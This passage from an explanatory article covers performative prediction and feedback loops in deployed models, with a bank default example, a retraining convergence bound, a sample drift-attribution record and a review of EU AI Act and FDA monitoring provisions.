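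Suppose a bank charges a group of customers a high interest rate if its model predicts that 20% or more of them will default, and otherwise a low one. At the high rate 30% default, and at the low rate 10% do. A model that predicts 30% is stable, because the bank charges the high rate, 30% default, and retraining gives 30% again. A model that predicts 10% is also stable, because it leads the bank to charge the low rate, at which 10% default. The first has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the second 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so only the second is optimal. If the bank starts with the first, its predictions will be right every year while three times as many customers default as would at the low rate. Retraining will never correct this, but offering the low rate to some randomly chosen customers would reveal it.

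An optimal model isn't necessarily desirable either, because optimality is defined only by prediction error. In the toy example from *Performative Prediction*, the stable model predicts a rate of 76.7% for cases with X = +1, which matches the actual rate. The model that is optimal for squared error predicts 90%, although the actual rate is then only 80%. Its error is still lower (0.170 against 0.179) because the exaggerated prediction pushes the actual rate closer to 100%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A hospital wouldn't want its model to reduce its error in this way.

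### How quickly retraining settles

Lee and Zrnic give a bound on how fast repeated retraining approaches a stable model when only part of the data responds to the model. After one round,

‖θ_new − θ_PS‖ ≤ [(1 − α)εβ/μ] × ‖θ_old − θ_PS‖

- ‖θ − θ_PS‖ is the distance between a model's parameters and those of the stable model.
- α is the share of the data that the model doesn't affect, as in their mixed formula.
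- ε limits how far the rest of the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.
- μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. (In the toy example, μ meant something else.)

If εβ/μ = 0.8 and all the data respond to the model (α = 0), each round leaves at most 80% of the distance. After five rounds, at most 0.8⁵ = 33% remains, and getting down to 1% could take 21 rounds. If only half of the data respond to the model (α = 0.5), the ratio falls to 0.4, and at most 0.4⁵ = 1% remains after five rounds. The unaffected data can also provide a guarantee where there would otherwise be none, since a ratio of 1.6 with α = 0 becomes 0.8 with α = 0.5.

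Retraining settles on the stable model only if that model stays fixed, and changes in the outside world move it. If each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to at most 0.8 times what it was, and the stable model then moves by one unit, the bound on the distance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. With a ratio of 0.4, it levels off at about 1.7 units. Lee and Zrnic prove a similar bound for the total loss, which exceeds the loss from always using the current stable model by at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance and the total distance that the stable model moves.

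The bound assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model. The bank example violates this assumption, because the customers' default rate jumped when the prediction reached 20%. The bound also assumes that the average loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not true for large neural networks. Finally, it assumes that each retraining finds that minimum exactly, as if the operators had unlimited data, and that the data depend only on the current model, not on habits people formed under earlier ones.

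Even when the assumptions hold, the bound doesn't guarantee that the stable model is optimal or good for anyone. Operators also can't calculate the ratio from ordinary logs, because it includes ε, which measures the model's influence. Lee and Zrnic analyse other methods, which search for the optimal model by deploying slightly altered versions and observing how the data change. Their guarantee for these methods weakens as the number of parameters grows, so it is little use for large models.

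### The attribution record

An assessor should be able to check a finding about the cause of drift without repeating the whole investigation. This is a record that the news app's operators might write, if each percentage came from one recommendation to each of 10,000 readers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding, 1 December 2026 | Sensational articles rose from 20% to 32% of recommendations in a year |
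| Paths considered | Reading histories, retraining on clicks, changed tastes, readers leaving, publishers' response |
| Comparison used | Replay of both models on inputs from readers with the new model and from a random holdout on the old one; a third random group had no recommender |
| Estimate (95% interval) | Behaviour change 3 points (1.7 to 4.3), influence 6 (4.8 to 7.2), world 3 (1.9 to 4.1); measured in the other order, behaviour change is 1 and influence 8 |
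| Untested assumptions | Publishers would have written much the same articles under the old model; the groups rarely share articles with each other |
| Result that would overturn the finding | After rebuilding the histories from raw clicks, the old model's figures for the two groups (29% and 23%) are within 2 points of each other |
| Response | Restore the old model; test a ranking that gives less weight to old clicks; set the reference to 21% |
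| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or the next major release if that comes sooner |

The list of paths should include those the operators couldn't measure, such as the publishers' response, which therefore also appears among the untested assumptions.

A finding of no influence needs a confidence interval, like any other finding. If a holdout of 100,000 readers shows no difference in how many open a sensational article each day, the true effect could still be up to about 0.25 percentage points in either direction.

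The operators should write down which result would overturn the finding before they look for it, and it should be a result they could obtain. "New evidence" is too vague. The entry in this record is a pipeline fault that could have produced a false estimate of influence, and an engineer could check for it in a few days.

The estimate needs an expiry date because it applies only to particular versions, users and dates. A company with daily releases can't repeat the analysis for each one, so it should set estimates to expire after a fixed period that is short compared with the time its AI system's influence takes to build up.

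### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the full text.

This narrow rule doesn't cover a readmission model with fixed parameters, even though the nurses' calls change the model's later data. It is unclear from the article whether a model that its developers retrain once a year "continues to learn". An unbiased prediction that changes people's behaviour may also fall outside the rule. A broader sentence in the same paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other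 systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of the data shifts that robustness has to address, alongside changes such as a new X-ray machine.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could include a sepsis model that changes the outcomes a mortality model predicts.

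The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements, for uses such as employment and education |
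| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements, for products under EU safety law |

Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers have to check have been postponed. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring requirement as in force with a grace period. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

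The Act also affects the choice of response. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that expects to retrain should therefore describe the retraining in that assessment.

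Article 4a, a new provision in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies beyond high-risk systems. It lets companies process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Companies aren't required to make these checks.

### FDA material on devices in use

The US Food and Drug Administration has mostly asked questions so far. On 30 September 2025 (Newberger 2025, *Request for Comments*), it asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists possible causes of changes in performance, including new clinical practices, different patients, altered data inputs and user behaviour. The agency also asks what should trigger a closer evaluation and how users' interactions affect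 performance over time. The document doesn't list the device's own effect on patients' outcomes as a cause, and it states that it is not guidance.

The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also covers monitoring after launch, according to MedTech Dive, and the agency has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned documents. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on monitoring devices with generative AI, among other subjects, in a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

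Under final guidance, a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes authorised in advance, and must then make those changes exactly as described (law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). If the plan includes regular retraining, it should also include a check for the device's own influence before each update.

None of these texts explicitly requires anyone to determine what caused a drift. Article 15(4) comes closest, since a developer can't address a feedback loop without looking for one, but it doesn't require the developer to work out how much of an observed change the loop explains. The bank whose model had settled at 30% could report correct predictions every year under a monitoring plan that tracked only accuracy, and nobody would have to check whether its interest rates had caused the defaults.
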